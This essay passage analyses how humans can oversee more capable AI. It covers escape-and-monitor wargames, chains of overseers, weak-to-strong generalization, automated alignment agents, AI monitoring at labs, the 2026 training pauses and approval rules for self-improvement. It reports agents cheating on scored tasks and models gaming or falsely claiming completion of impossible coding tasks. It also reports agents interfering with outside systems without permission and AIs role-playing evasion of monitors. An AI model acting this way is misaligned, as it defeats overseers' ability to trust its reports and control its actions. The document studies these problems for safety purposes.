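In Wargames, the overseer gained more from ability than its opponent and still lost. More capable monitors did better, and more capable AIs were hardly any better at escaping, but the monitors started so far behind that their success rate was the lowest across the four tasks. Engels and colleagues therefore recommend oversight tasks in which the overseer starts ahead and also gains more from ability. Backdoor Code does not meet the second condition because stronger models were more likely to produce a working fault, though they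 were no better at concealing one.

The models in these games date from early 2025 or before, and they deceived the overseer because they were instructed to. Role-playing an escape is also very different from escaping. As a test of Conitzer's comparison, the games are too harsh because the owner in his comparison isn't trying to fool her dog. They are also too mild, because the dog has no idea what a country is, whereas every model in these games knew what a program or a killer was.

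### Chains of overseers

Engels and colleagues also studied chains, in which an AI that people trust oversees a slightly more capable one, which then oversees the next. Each overseer faces a smaller capability gap, but the chain works only if every step succeeds.

For a worked example, take a target AI that is 400 points more capable than the first overseer. Assume that each extra point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating on either side of the game, and that an overseer has a 300-point advantage over an equally capable opponent. In a chain of n steps, each overseer's rating is 300 − 400/n points above its opponent's, which gives these results:

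- One step: the overseer is 100 points behind and succeeds 36% of the time.
- Two steps: each overseer is 100 points ahead and succeeds 64% of the time, so the chain succeeds 41% of the time (0.64 × 0.64).
- Three steps: each overseer is 167 points ahead and succeeds 72% of the time, so the chain succeeds 38% of the time.
- Four steps: each overseer is 200 points ahead and succeeds 76% of the time, so the chain succeeds 33% of the time.

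Splitting the gap in two helps because it puts each overseer ahead of its opponent instead of behind. Splitting it further makes each step safer, but the extra steps raise the overall risk of failure. An overseer with a 300-point advantage fails 15% of the time even against an equally capable opponent, and a chain of ten steps would succeed only 13% of the time.

The size of the overseer's advantage matters more than the number of steps. With an 800-point advantage, a chain of two or three steps succeeds 94% of the time. With no advantage, the best option is a single step, which succeeds 9% of the time. A developer would gain more from finding a task that favours the overseer than from adding intermediate AIs.

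Even a 94% success rate is far below what people require of other dangerous technologies. Engels and colleagues mention that the United States requires aircraft to have a fatality rate below one in 100,000 per hour. If developers needed a new chain every six months, and each succeeded 94% of the time, there would be about a 50% chance of at least one failure within five and a half years.

The calculation treats the steps as independent, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real steps might not be. Overseers with the same strengths and blind spots would tend to succeed or fail together, so the chain would succeed more often than the formula predicts. But an AI that passed with a subtle fault might be a worse overseer at the next step. The formula also assumes an AI is trustworthy once its overseer has won, although winning a game shows only that the overseer stopped one attempt.

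### Strong models that learn from weak ones

An AI that is not trying to defeat its overseer might do better than the overseer's judgement would suggest. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI, at a time when GPT-4 was the company's strongest model. They first trained a small model on a task with correct answers. The small model then labelled new examples, making some mistakes, and a large model trained on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling for its performance. They measured how much of the difference the large model (the student) recovered despite its weak supervisor:

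share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

A student that gets 75% of questions right has recovered half the gap between a supervisor that gets 60% and a ceiling of 90%. A student that only copied its supervisor would recover none of it.

On 22 sets of language tasks, GPT-4 was trained on labels from a much weaker model, at the level of GPT-2, and typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two. Burns and colleagues think this is possible because a large model has already learned a great deal from its training text, so the supervisor only has to show it which task to do. Larger student models also copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones.

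The researchers then rewarded the student for keeping its own confident answers even when the overseer disagreed. In the most unequal pairing, this raised the share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. This success is awkward for anyone who wants to guide an AI, because the student improves by overruling its overseer. That is fine when the overseer has made a mistake about grammar, but if the two disagree about what the overseer wants, the student may be the one who is wrong.

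The results were worst for predicting which of two answers people would prefer, the task closest to how companies train chatbots. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Yang and colleagues raise a related problem, that human feedback may no longer be informative enough to improve a model once it reaches human level in a field.

On chess puzzles, Burns and colleagues found that students recovered a good share of small performance gaps but little of large ones, so the researchers also tried a chain, with two models of intermediate size between the supervisor and the final student. This helped considerably. The same method produced only small gains on language tasks and none at predicting people's preferences, where students had recovered no smaller a share of large gaps than of small ones without it.

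"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" describes two limits on what its experiment could prove. The large models had read text by people who knew the right answers, which may have made the models' knowledge artificially easy to draw out. A superhuman model's knowledge might not appear in any text. Such a model would probably also be very good at predicting what people say, so it might learn to reproduce human errors more easily than GPT-4 reproduced a small model's errors.

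A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), came to similar conclusions. It attributes the main limits to the weak supervisor and to the training objective. The supervisor has to be accurate on new cases and well calibrated, meaning it is confident only when it is likely to be right. If the student trains too long on the supervisor's labels, it will learn the errors too. Burns and colleagues had seen this happen when the gap between supervisor and student was large. The student often improved at first, then got worse before it had gone through the examples once. They could tell when to stop only by checking against the correct answers, which nobody would have for a superhuman model.

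### AI agents that do alignment research

If people can't find good enough ways to oversee a stronger AI, they might ask AI to find them. Anthropic has begun to automate parts of alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude agents the problem that Burns and colleagues had studied. Anthropic announced the work in *Automated Alignment Researchers* in April 2026, partly in response to the question of what to do once models become smarter than people.

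The task was again to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% within five days, for about $18,000.

However, the agents could check how well each method worked, as often as they wanted, using a scoring program that held the correct answers. People overseeing a superintelligence would have no such answer key, so the methods are useful only if they carry over to tasks without one. The best method also worked on mathematics and code, but another failed on code. When Wen and colleagues tried a leading method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's own training system, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they applied the method poorly, but also observe that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they work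 with.

A larger study followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten faults that researchers already know how to measure, including deception, inventing facts, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, reading earlier research, proposing training methods and testing them on small open models. Each attempt allowed about half an hour of training, and the agents could not have the small model imitate a stronger one.

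For each fault, the agents tried to improve the model's results on three to five benchmarks. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed, and the agents had to raise the geometric mean of these scores. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving on one benchmark and ignoring the others. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

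According to a summary by Anthropic, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also worked for almost all the faults when tested with Petri, a tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. This is good evidence that the agents changed how the models behaved, rather than just teaching them to pass particular tests.

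The agents' lead over human researchers is less impressive than it looks. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the distance, while proposals from six researchers closed 20% on average. But the agents' figure is for the best of many attempts, and the researchers could not revise their proposals after seeing the results. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method performed only 20% better than the best human proposal.

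Chen and colleagues started 30 more runs from ideas that people had written and found that these runs did no better than runs without such ideas. Wen and colleagues had found that giving each agent a different starting direction helped a great deal, so it is unclear how much this kind of direction helps. In both studies, people still chose the problems and the tests, which made up most of their guidance.

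In the August study, Claude Sonnet 5 also wrote training data for a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The two models scored 156 and 158 on a general index of capability. After about 60 hours, the best result was an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The winning method used only about 2,400 training examples. Both scores cover just the ten faults that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, while Anthropic's own training has to deal with many others. Because the capability gap was so small, the experiment is also weak evidence about overseeing an AI far more capable than its overseer.

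Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score, and excluded these attempts from the results. The agents were copies of Claude Opus 4.8, which also made the final decision on whether an agent had cheated, so it might have missed anything it doesn't regard as cheating. Anthropic is fairly confident that it caught most cases because the model's bad intentions still tend to show in its written reasoning, but warns that this might not be true of future models.

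Chen and colleagues first published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "Reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterized failures, which is fairer to the evidence. They acknowledge that the agents have nothing to work on if a fault is too new or rare to have a benchmark. Some faults may appear only after an AI has worked on its own for days, so experiments on them would take much longer. Alignment research might then fall behind capability research, where feedback is easier to get. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

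### Research that is convincing and wrong

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the British government's AI Security Institute consider what could happen when AI agents take over the parts of alignment research that no benchmark can score. They examine a plan in which each generation of agents helps people estimate the probability that the next generation is not scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of its own). If the estimate is good enough, developers deploy the new agents, which then help assess their successors.

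Even if the agents are not scheming or sabotaging the research, it could still persuade everyone that a dangerous AI was safe, because much of it depends on questions that people tend to get wrong and that have no clear test of success. For instance, researchers may have to infer from a model's honesty in an experiment whether it would be honest if it had real power, and they could test this directly only by giving it that power.

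Combining the evidence is another such task. Ten studies might all suggest that a new model is safe, each with a one in ten chance of being misleading. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is one in ten billion. If they all rely on one assumption about how models work, and that assumption has a one in ten chance of being false, the chance that all ten are misleading could be one in ten. Bowkis and colleagues worry that agents with the same weights and training would produce many studies with hidden connections of this kind. The overall estimate could then be badly wrong even if every study were sound by its own standards.

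Human researchers also share assumptions, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect AI errors to be harder to find. If developers train agents to produce research that reviewers approve of, the training removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the others. Agents can also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. The agents would produce far more research than people could read carefully, and people might not be able to understand some of their arguments.

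Scientists also make systematic errors, and usually correct them eventually. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and then the theory of relativity forced them to give it up. Their mistake put nobody in danger, but researchers who wrongly concluded that a powerful AI was safe might discover the error only after deploying it.

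Some evidence suggests that current models produce misleading work. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such tasks 29% of the time. But people can catch many of these errors fairly easily, so the reports don't show how common undetected errors are. Nor have Bowkis and colleagues shown that AI research contains more undetected errors than human research, and AI reviewers might find mistakes that people have missed for years. To test this, Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents continue research projects whose results are too recent to have been in their training data, so that researchers can check the agents' work against answers the agents haven't seen.

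One possible remedy is to train agents on research tasks that people can judge, and hope that they do equally well on tasks that people can't. But people would have to judge those other tasks to find out whether this had worked. They could instead break a difficult judgement into easier ones, as in a debate where the judge only has to settle one disputed point. Bowkis and colleagues think this could help, but some of the smaller judgements would still be difficult, and someone would have to combine the answers without overlooking the connections between them.

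None of this contradicts the August study. Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and colleagues and say they chose faults that have benchmarks partly because automating that work is safer. The two groups differ mainly in emphasis, since Chen and colleagues study how much AI can do with a good test, while Bowkis and colleagues study what happens without one. Agents could write more of the tests, but a flaw in a test would then affect all the research that used it.

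### The last AI that people align

Conitzer argues that a fully automated alignment researcher would be the last AI that people aligned. If so, everything afterwards would depend on how well they had aligned it. Besides having good intentions, that AI would have to judge successors more capable than itself, choose successors that could do the same, and notice problems that nobody had thought of when people were still involved. In the worked example, the chain of two overseers failed more often than it succeeded, even though the first overseer was entirely trustworthy.

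He considers one exception, an AI that could simulate people perfectly. It might consult the simulations, which would arguably be a way of asking people. Nobody can yet simulate people perfectly, and an imperfect simulation would rely on what the AI had learned about people, which is part of what its makers were trying to get right.

Conitzer accepts that some automated alignment work would be better than none if companies are going to start recursive self-improvement anyway, but he calls relying on it a "Hail Mary". He thinks people need to stay involved partly because in the past two years leading models have failed in new ways that he isn't sure anyone clearly anticipated. A benchmark written before those failures appeared would not have covered them.

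People could hand over the research gradually and stop while they could still judge it, but they might not notice when they had lost that ability. The judge in the debate game gives a verdict whether the gap is 40 points or 400, and a guess looks the same as an informed verdict. Engels and colleagues could tell them apart because they knew the right answers.

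## How AI laboratories direct research done by their own systems

AI companies don't know the right answers to most of the research questions they now give their own models, so they can't test their supervision as Engels and colleagues tested the judge in the debate game. At Anthropic and OpenAI, AI still does much of the work of building the next models while people direct it. Most of the evidence about how this works comes from the companies themselves, which want to appear both advanced and in control.

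### How much of the work AI does

According to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders have estimated 90% or more, but they also counted scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure may be slightly low, because the company can't trace every line to its author and other programs generate some of the remaining code automatically.

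The share of code that Claude writes doesn't show who is in charge, since a novelist can dictate a whole book without typing any of it. But Claude does much more than a typist, because Anthropic's engineers now supply the goal and can leave the method to Claude.

According to an index Anthropic published in September, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without people. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the upper levels. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads" and a person only supervises. At AL5, it would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution on its own.

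In February, less than 1% of the work was at AL4. In August, Anthropic placed more than 90% of the work at AL3 or above and none at AL5. Subtracting the AL4 share leaves at least 64% at AL3, where AI does the work under close human direction, so this was still the usual arrangement.

Conitzer gives a small example of AI leading research while a human chooses only the goal. As an ordinary user, he asked an AI to train the largest language model it could from scratch, without telling it how. The AI did so, and when he asked for improvements, it tried several, apparently with some success. The resulting model was still poor, which he attributes to its small scale.

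Claude produced the ratings in Anthropic's index. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, describes the procedure. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude studied how staff did the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude evaluator then assigned the ratings. People would need a long time to rate so many tasks, but if Claude tends to mistake a quick glance by an engineer for supervision, both the study and the ratings could contain the same error. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its own employees have. These evaluators could compare a sample of the ratings with what staff do.

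OpenAI also relies on its own measurements. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it announced that it had an automated research intern, by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of running time as a workday. An agent may achieve much more or much less in eight hours than a person would, so this doesn't mean that agents did three-quarters of the research.

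### What people still decide

OpenAI says its staff still make the main decisions about research. As evidence, the company classified its coding agents' text by the type of work it was for, and found that very little of it was high-level planning. But important decisions can be short: "Drop the second experiment and double the size of the first" is eleven words long and could occupy a team for a month. An agent that wrote very little planning text could still steer the research if people usually took its advice.

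OpenAI found that, over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would have taken a person four to eight hours. An AI classified the sessions, and the company excluded those with uncertain outcomes. An intervention could be anything from providing a new research plan to supplying a missing file name, so the figure shows that agents needed help but not how much of that help was direction.

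Anthropic tested whether Claude could make some of the decisions that people now make. It found 129 moments in research sessions when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. It showed various models only the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

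Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the researcher chose badly. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. A researcher who always followed Claude's advice would therefore avoid some detours but give up some good ideas. She can't tell in advance whether her own choice is a good one, and the test doesn't show how often researchers choose well. The results suggest that researchers' judgement was still useful in early 2026, though the models were catching up.

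People also decide what the research is for. In one week of July, safety work used about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic devoted to AI research and development, and about 12% of the portion devoted to AI-driven research. In *AI is now building AI*, Raj reports the company's caution that safety research can take a lot of time without needing as much computing power as training large models. The percentages therefore don't measure how much effort the company puts into safety, but they do describe an allocation that people could change quickly.

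Some researchers may be losing touch with the details of their work. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours to help colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding them. Using agents saves time, but people also learn how experiments fail at such meetings. An Anthropic employee describes days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". One remark doesn't show how common this is, but it describes the loss of expertise that Chan and colleagues warned about.

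### How fast the feedback loop runs

People need time to make these decisions, so it matters how much AI is speeding up the research. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that people produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

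Kwa (2026), writing for the independent evaluator METR, calculated that eight times as much code, if it was as good and as concise as before, would mean that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. This is his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it. He says that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

Researchers who produce twice as much don't necessarily improve their models twice as fast, because they may have to wait for computing power or for one another. In a September 2026 system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI.

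From August to October, METR used internal data and staff interviews to investigate the pace of progress inside Anthropic. According to a summary by Globaia, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or three times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up, mainly by helping researchers rather than by working alone. On these central estimates, AI's contribution would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the earlier one. This is slightly less than double, so METR's finding may be compatible with Anthropic's.

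A process can be twice as fast as before and still depend on a growing supply of people and chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked whether AI progress could keep accelerating without that supply, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score based on many benchmarks, and followed an improvement once round the loop:

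- Increasing research effort by 1% eventually makes training methods about 1% more efficient.
- Making training methods 1% more efficient raises capability by about 0.065 points.
- Each extra point of capability raises research productivity by some percentage, x.

The acceleration sustains itself only if the last step returns more than the original 1%:

0.065 × x > 1

So x must be above about 15. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reported productivity gains that x has been about 9 since coding agents appeared.

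When x is 9, a 1% increase in research effort improves AI enough to add about another 0.6%. That leads to a further 0.3%, and so on, until the total increase approaches 2.4%. The feedback amplifies every investment in research, but each round adds less than the one before. If x were 15.4, each round would add as much as the one before, and if x were higher, each would add more.

Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation, and all three numbers are uncertain. They also think x has been rising. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, though nobody outside the company knows how large the share is. The loop could cross the threshold soon if this continues.

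The speedup from using AI to do AI research could also weaken. Experiments might need more computing power than companies can buy, or research might be held up by decisions that only people make well. AI may be most helpful with the parts of the work that are easy to test, and some of those can only be improved so far. For example, if a piece of code already uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed on that chip. Progress on such parts would speed up research for a while, after which the parts that AI had not improved would limit the overall pace.

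Even if a loop of AI systems improving AI eventually stops producing gains, it can produce more changes than people can examine. If human review slows the loop, a company in a hurry has a reason to review less.

### When approval is more than a formality

Human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Suppose an engineer used to spend an hour a day reading her colleagues' code. If each of them now submits eight times as much, reading it with the same care would take her whole working day. Her company could slow down, hire more reviewers, have AI do some of the reviewing, or accept less careful reviews.

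Anthropic has a Claude reviewer read proposed changes before they can enter the codebase. When the company ran this reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the claude.ai website. This is a real gain because skilled engineers had missed these bugs, but the reviewer would also have missed about two-thirds of them.

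Conitzer's bail judge may have plenty of time and still never go against the program that labels defendants high-risk. Conitzer poses this as a question and gives no figures on how often judges disagree with such programs. Court records alone would not show whether a judge used her own judgment, because one who considered every case and agreed with the program would leave the same record as one who copied its labels.

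The judge's approval is more than a formality only if she would sometimes refuse when the program is wrong. To do that, she needs information that doesn't come from the program, such as her own impression of the defendant. She also needs to be free to refuse without first proving the program wrong. Writing down her own decision before seeing the score might help.

An engineer who reviews an agent's proposal could similarly write down what she expects the change to do before she reads the agent's explanation. Her company could also test its reviewers by slipping in changes with known faults. If reviewers approve 98% of ordinary changes, the changes may be very good or the reviewers may not be reading them. If they also approve 95 out of 100 faulty changes, their approval is very weak evidence that a change is good. But the test covers only faults that somebody knows how to plant, and Conitzer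 is more worried about people who no longer understand a step and approve it because the AI argues that it is safe.

The number of agents makes all this harder. Mint reports that in August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. If 1,000 people reviewed them (a hypothetical number), each person would have 30 agents to review and 16 minutes for each agent in an eight-hour day. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month. Each of the 1,000 reviewers would have to check more than a million decisions, or more than 100 a minute in a working month of 160 hours.

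Anthropic uses automated systems to do nearly all the checking of its AI agents' actions. One monitor examines every action before the agent carries it out. In one month it blocked about 21,000 actions, or one in 47,000. Another system reviews what agents have already done, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and sends about 50 of the most serious cases to people.

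Human supervision still has value. The head of a hospital can run it well without watching every injection if she sets the rules and hears about serious mistakes. But the 50 cases are useful only if the monitors choose them well. If the monitors fail to recognise some kind of fault, it will not be among those cases, and the people reading them will have no reason to suspect it.

Reading a random sample of transcripts would help a little. If a fault appeared in one transcript in a thousand, people reading 50 a week would come across it about once every 20 weeks, and they would still have to recognise it. Many agents run on the same model, so they are less independent of one another than hospital staff, and one unnoticed fault could affect thousands of them.

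### What the pauses of 2026 showed

Events at OpenAI in 2026 provide better evidence that people can stop the research AI systems do than that they can follow it. On July 20, the company shut down a service it used for training, and later restored it with tighter restrictions. In August, it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful attempts, for its latest models intended for release. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models. Both pauses followed incidents in which the company's agents interfered with outside computer systems without permission.

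In each case people gave the order and the company carried it out. OpenAI reports no attempt by a model to prevent the first pause. That is reassuring about the AI of 2026, which is not superintelligent and depends on people for its computing power, but it is weak evidence about an AI that could copy itself elsewhere or persuade its overseers to let it continue.

During the first pause, some research resumed under stronger controls while the rest waited. On August 7, OpenAI restricted its new Astra model to more secure research environments because early signs suggested it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power assigned to reinforcement learning for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. But the amount assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of that drop. These figures imply that the total fell by about 2%.

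The restriction kept a risky model in a safer place, as OpenAI wanted. It hardly reduced training, because researchers found other uses for the chips. Those calling for a coordinated slowdown would also have to decide what happens to the computing power that a pause frees.

People can stop a training run without knowing what the model has learned, but deciding when to resume takes more understanding. OpenAI used the pause to strengthen its research environments, look for ways to break out of them and extend its monitoring. Most of the Astra computing power it used between July 20 and August 6 went to testing such improvements. It also says it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

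Better barriers make it harder for an agent to repeat what it did, but people still won't know why it did it or whether the next model will have the same tendency. The people who ordered a pause can use it to redirect the work if they can investigate these questions themselves. If they have to rely on the agents' own explanation of what went wrong, they are in the same position as the judge with the risk score.

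## Proposals to require human approval for self-improvement

A company that pauses its own research also decides when to resume it, as OpenAI did in 2026. Some scientists and lawmakers want a firmer rule that would bar an AI from improving itself until people approve.

The plainest proposal came from a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), where Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other scientists from China and the West agreed on five red lines for AI. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists them. One is that an AI should not be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help. This rule also covers building new systems that are at least as capable, so an AI could not get round it by designing a successor. The other red lines concern seeking power, helping to develop weapons,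 cyberattacks and deception.

Because the rule includes the words "able to", an AI that could train a better successor on its own would cross the line even if it had never tried. Elsewhere in the statement, the standard is easier to meet. Developers would only have to show that their systems will not cross the lines, and a secure enough sandbox might satisfy that. Governments would register large training runs, and countries with weaker rules would lose access to world markets.

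According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, 24 experts signed the proposal, including Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) reports that Chinese officials were enthusiastic when they heard it the next day. But the signatories could not bind any government or company.

### What counts as improvement, approval and help

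Some cases are easy to judge. If an agent breaks into a server, copies its weights there and secretly trains a more capable version, it has both copied and improved itself without human approval or help.

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to make her company's next model better at chemistry. The agent chooses the training examples, writes the code, runs the small experiments and summarises the results on one page. She reads the page and starts the full training run. The new model will be more capable than the agent, so this counts as an improvement under the statement, and she explicitly approved it. It is less clear whether she helped. She set the goal and provided the chips. If that is enough, the requirement of help adds almost nothing, because no AI can yet train a large model without somebody's hardware. If she must do part of the research herself, the rule forbids fully automated AI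 research even when people have approved every step.

The value of the reviewer's approval is also doubtful, because she knows only what the agent wrote. The red line on deception is meant to address part of this problem. Under it, no AI should be able to consistently mislead its designers about whether it might cross the other red lines. But an agent could write honestly and still leave out something the reviewer needed to know.

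It is unclear which small changes count as self-improvement. An agent that adds a line about running tests to its own instructions has arguably improved itself. If every such change needed human approval, people would approve thousands a day without reading them. If only large changes needed approval, someone would have to decide in advance how large, and a small change can still be harmful. The unsafe habit that Roesner and Kohno's agents passed on came from a single standing instruction. A usable rule would probably have to depend on what a change affects rather than its size, and require approval for any change that affects the evaluator, the permissions or the way later versions learn.

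### Thresholds, a letter and a speed limit

Companies already have their own rules about dangerous capabilities. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI developers promised to set thresholds for severe risks. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that they also promised not to develop or deploy a system whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. Anthropic's version, the Responsible Scaling Policy, requires more safeguards as models reach particular thresholds.

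A threshold for automated research could be a certain pace of progress. Anthropic checked for something similar in its September system card: whether AI had caused a sustained doubling of that pace. Such a threshold is hard to apply in time, because a speed-up can be called sustained only after it has lasted a while, and by then AI has already done the work in question. The pace is also hard to measure. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up was so uncertain that even an evaluator with inside access could not have said with confidence whether the company had crossed the threshold.

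The company also sets the threshold, measures against it and decides what happens next. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with SB 53, a California AI law, alongside its own policy. He takes this as a sign that, if it has to, a company will write one document for the law and another for actual use.

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to one count in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the signatories made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff,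 but they included Jakub Pachocki and several of Anthropic's founders.

Nate Soares thought the letter was too soft. He wrote that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once. The letter also leaves out who would decide to slow down and when. This was partly deliberate, because people who disagree about when to slow down can still agree that it should be possible, and it takes time to build the means of checking on a rival.

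In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed three more specific steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): outside evaluators who work inside each company with much the same access as employees, common standards and limits on pace among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Anthropic committed only to the first step. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

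None of these steps includes approval, but a sequel at the end of November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), came closer. It outlined a law that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". After training a powerful new model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to make later models more capable. NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026) reports that safety work would be exempt and that Anthropic is already trying a 14-day wait. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026) adds that regulators could extend the mandatory wait, and quotes Amodei's comparison with a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away.

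A fixed waiting period for each new model matters more as self-improvement gets faster. If each generation of models needs the previous one to build it, a 90-day wait allows at most about four generations a year, and a 14-day wait about 26, even if AI cuts the building time to almost nothing. But the wait doesn't limit how much each generation improves on the last, and companies could keep using older models in the meantime.

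Amodei's waiting period also differs from the Beijing rule in that the company may go ahead when the time is up unless someone objects, whereas the Beijing rule requires approval first. A regulator who had not understood the new model in 90 days would have to admit it and ask for more time.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, is much stricter. It would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill would halt work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations until the department had staff and safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. After that, companies would need the department's authorization to develop such systems, and superintelligence would stay illegal, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban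 powerful AI in the US*. Certain reckless violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

| Proposal | Who decides | What triggers action | What must then happen | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing red line | Governments, on evidence from developers | An AI could copy or improve itself without approval and help | Nobody develops or deploys it | No |
| Company frameworks | The company | A model reaches the company's threshold | More safeguards, or no development or deployment | The pledges are voluntary |
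| "Pacing the Frontier" | Left open | Left open | Governments prepare tools for a slowdown | No |
| Amodei's three steps | Companies, later governments | No fixed trigger | Outside evaluators, then shared limits on pace | Only voluntary promises on the first step |
| Amodei's waiting period | Regulators | A company finishes training a powerful model | A wait of 60 to 90 days | No, but Anthropic is trying 14 days |
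| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new federal department | Training passes 10²⁵ operations | A pause, then authorization | Only if it becomes law |

Both the House and the Senate versions of the bill were still in committee in November. Another Democrat, Ro Khanna, planned a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, according to Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026). The Democrats take over Congress in January, but Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* notes that Donald Trump can veto whatever it passes, and one of his executive orders rules out mandatory licences before a model's release. So far, the White House has produced a voluntary accord with AI companies and a hotline with China for reporting incidents. Amodei says the accord recommends steps like his embedded evaluators.

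### On what grounds should people say yes?

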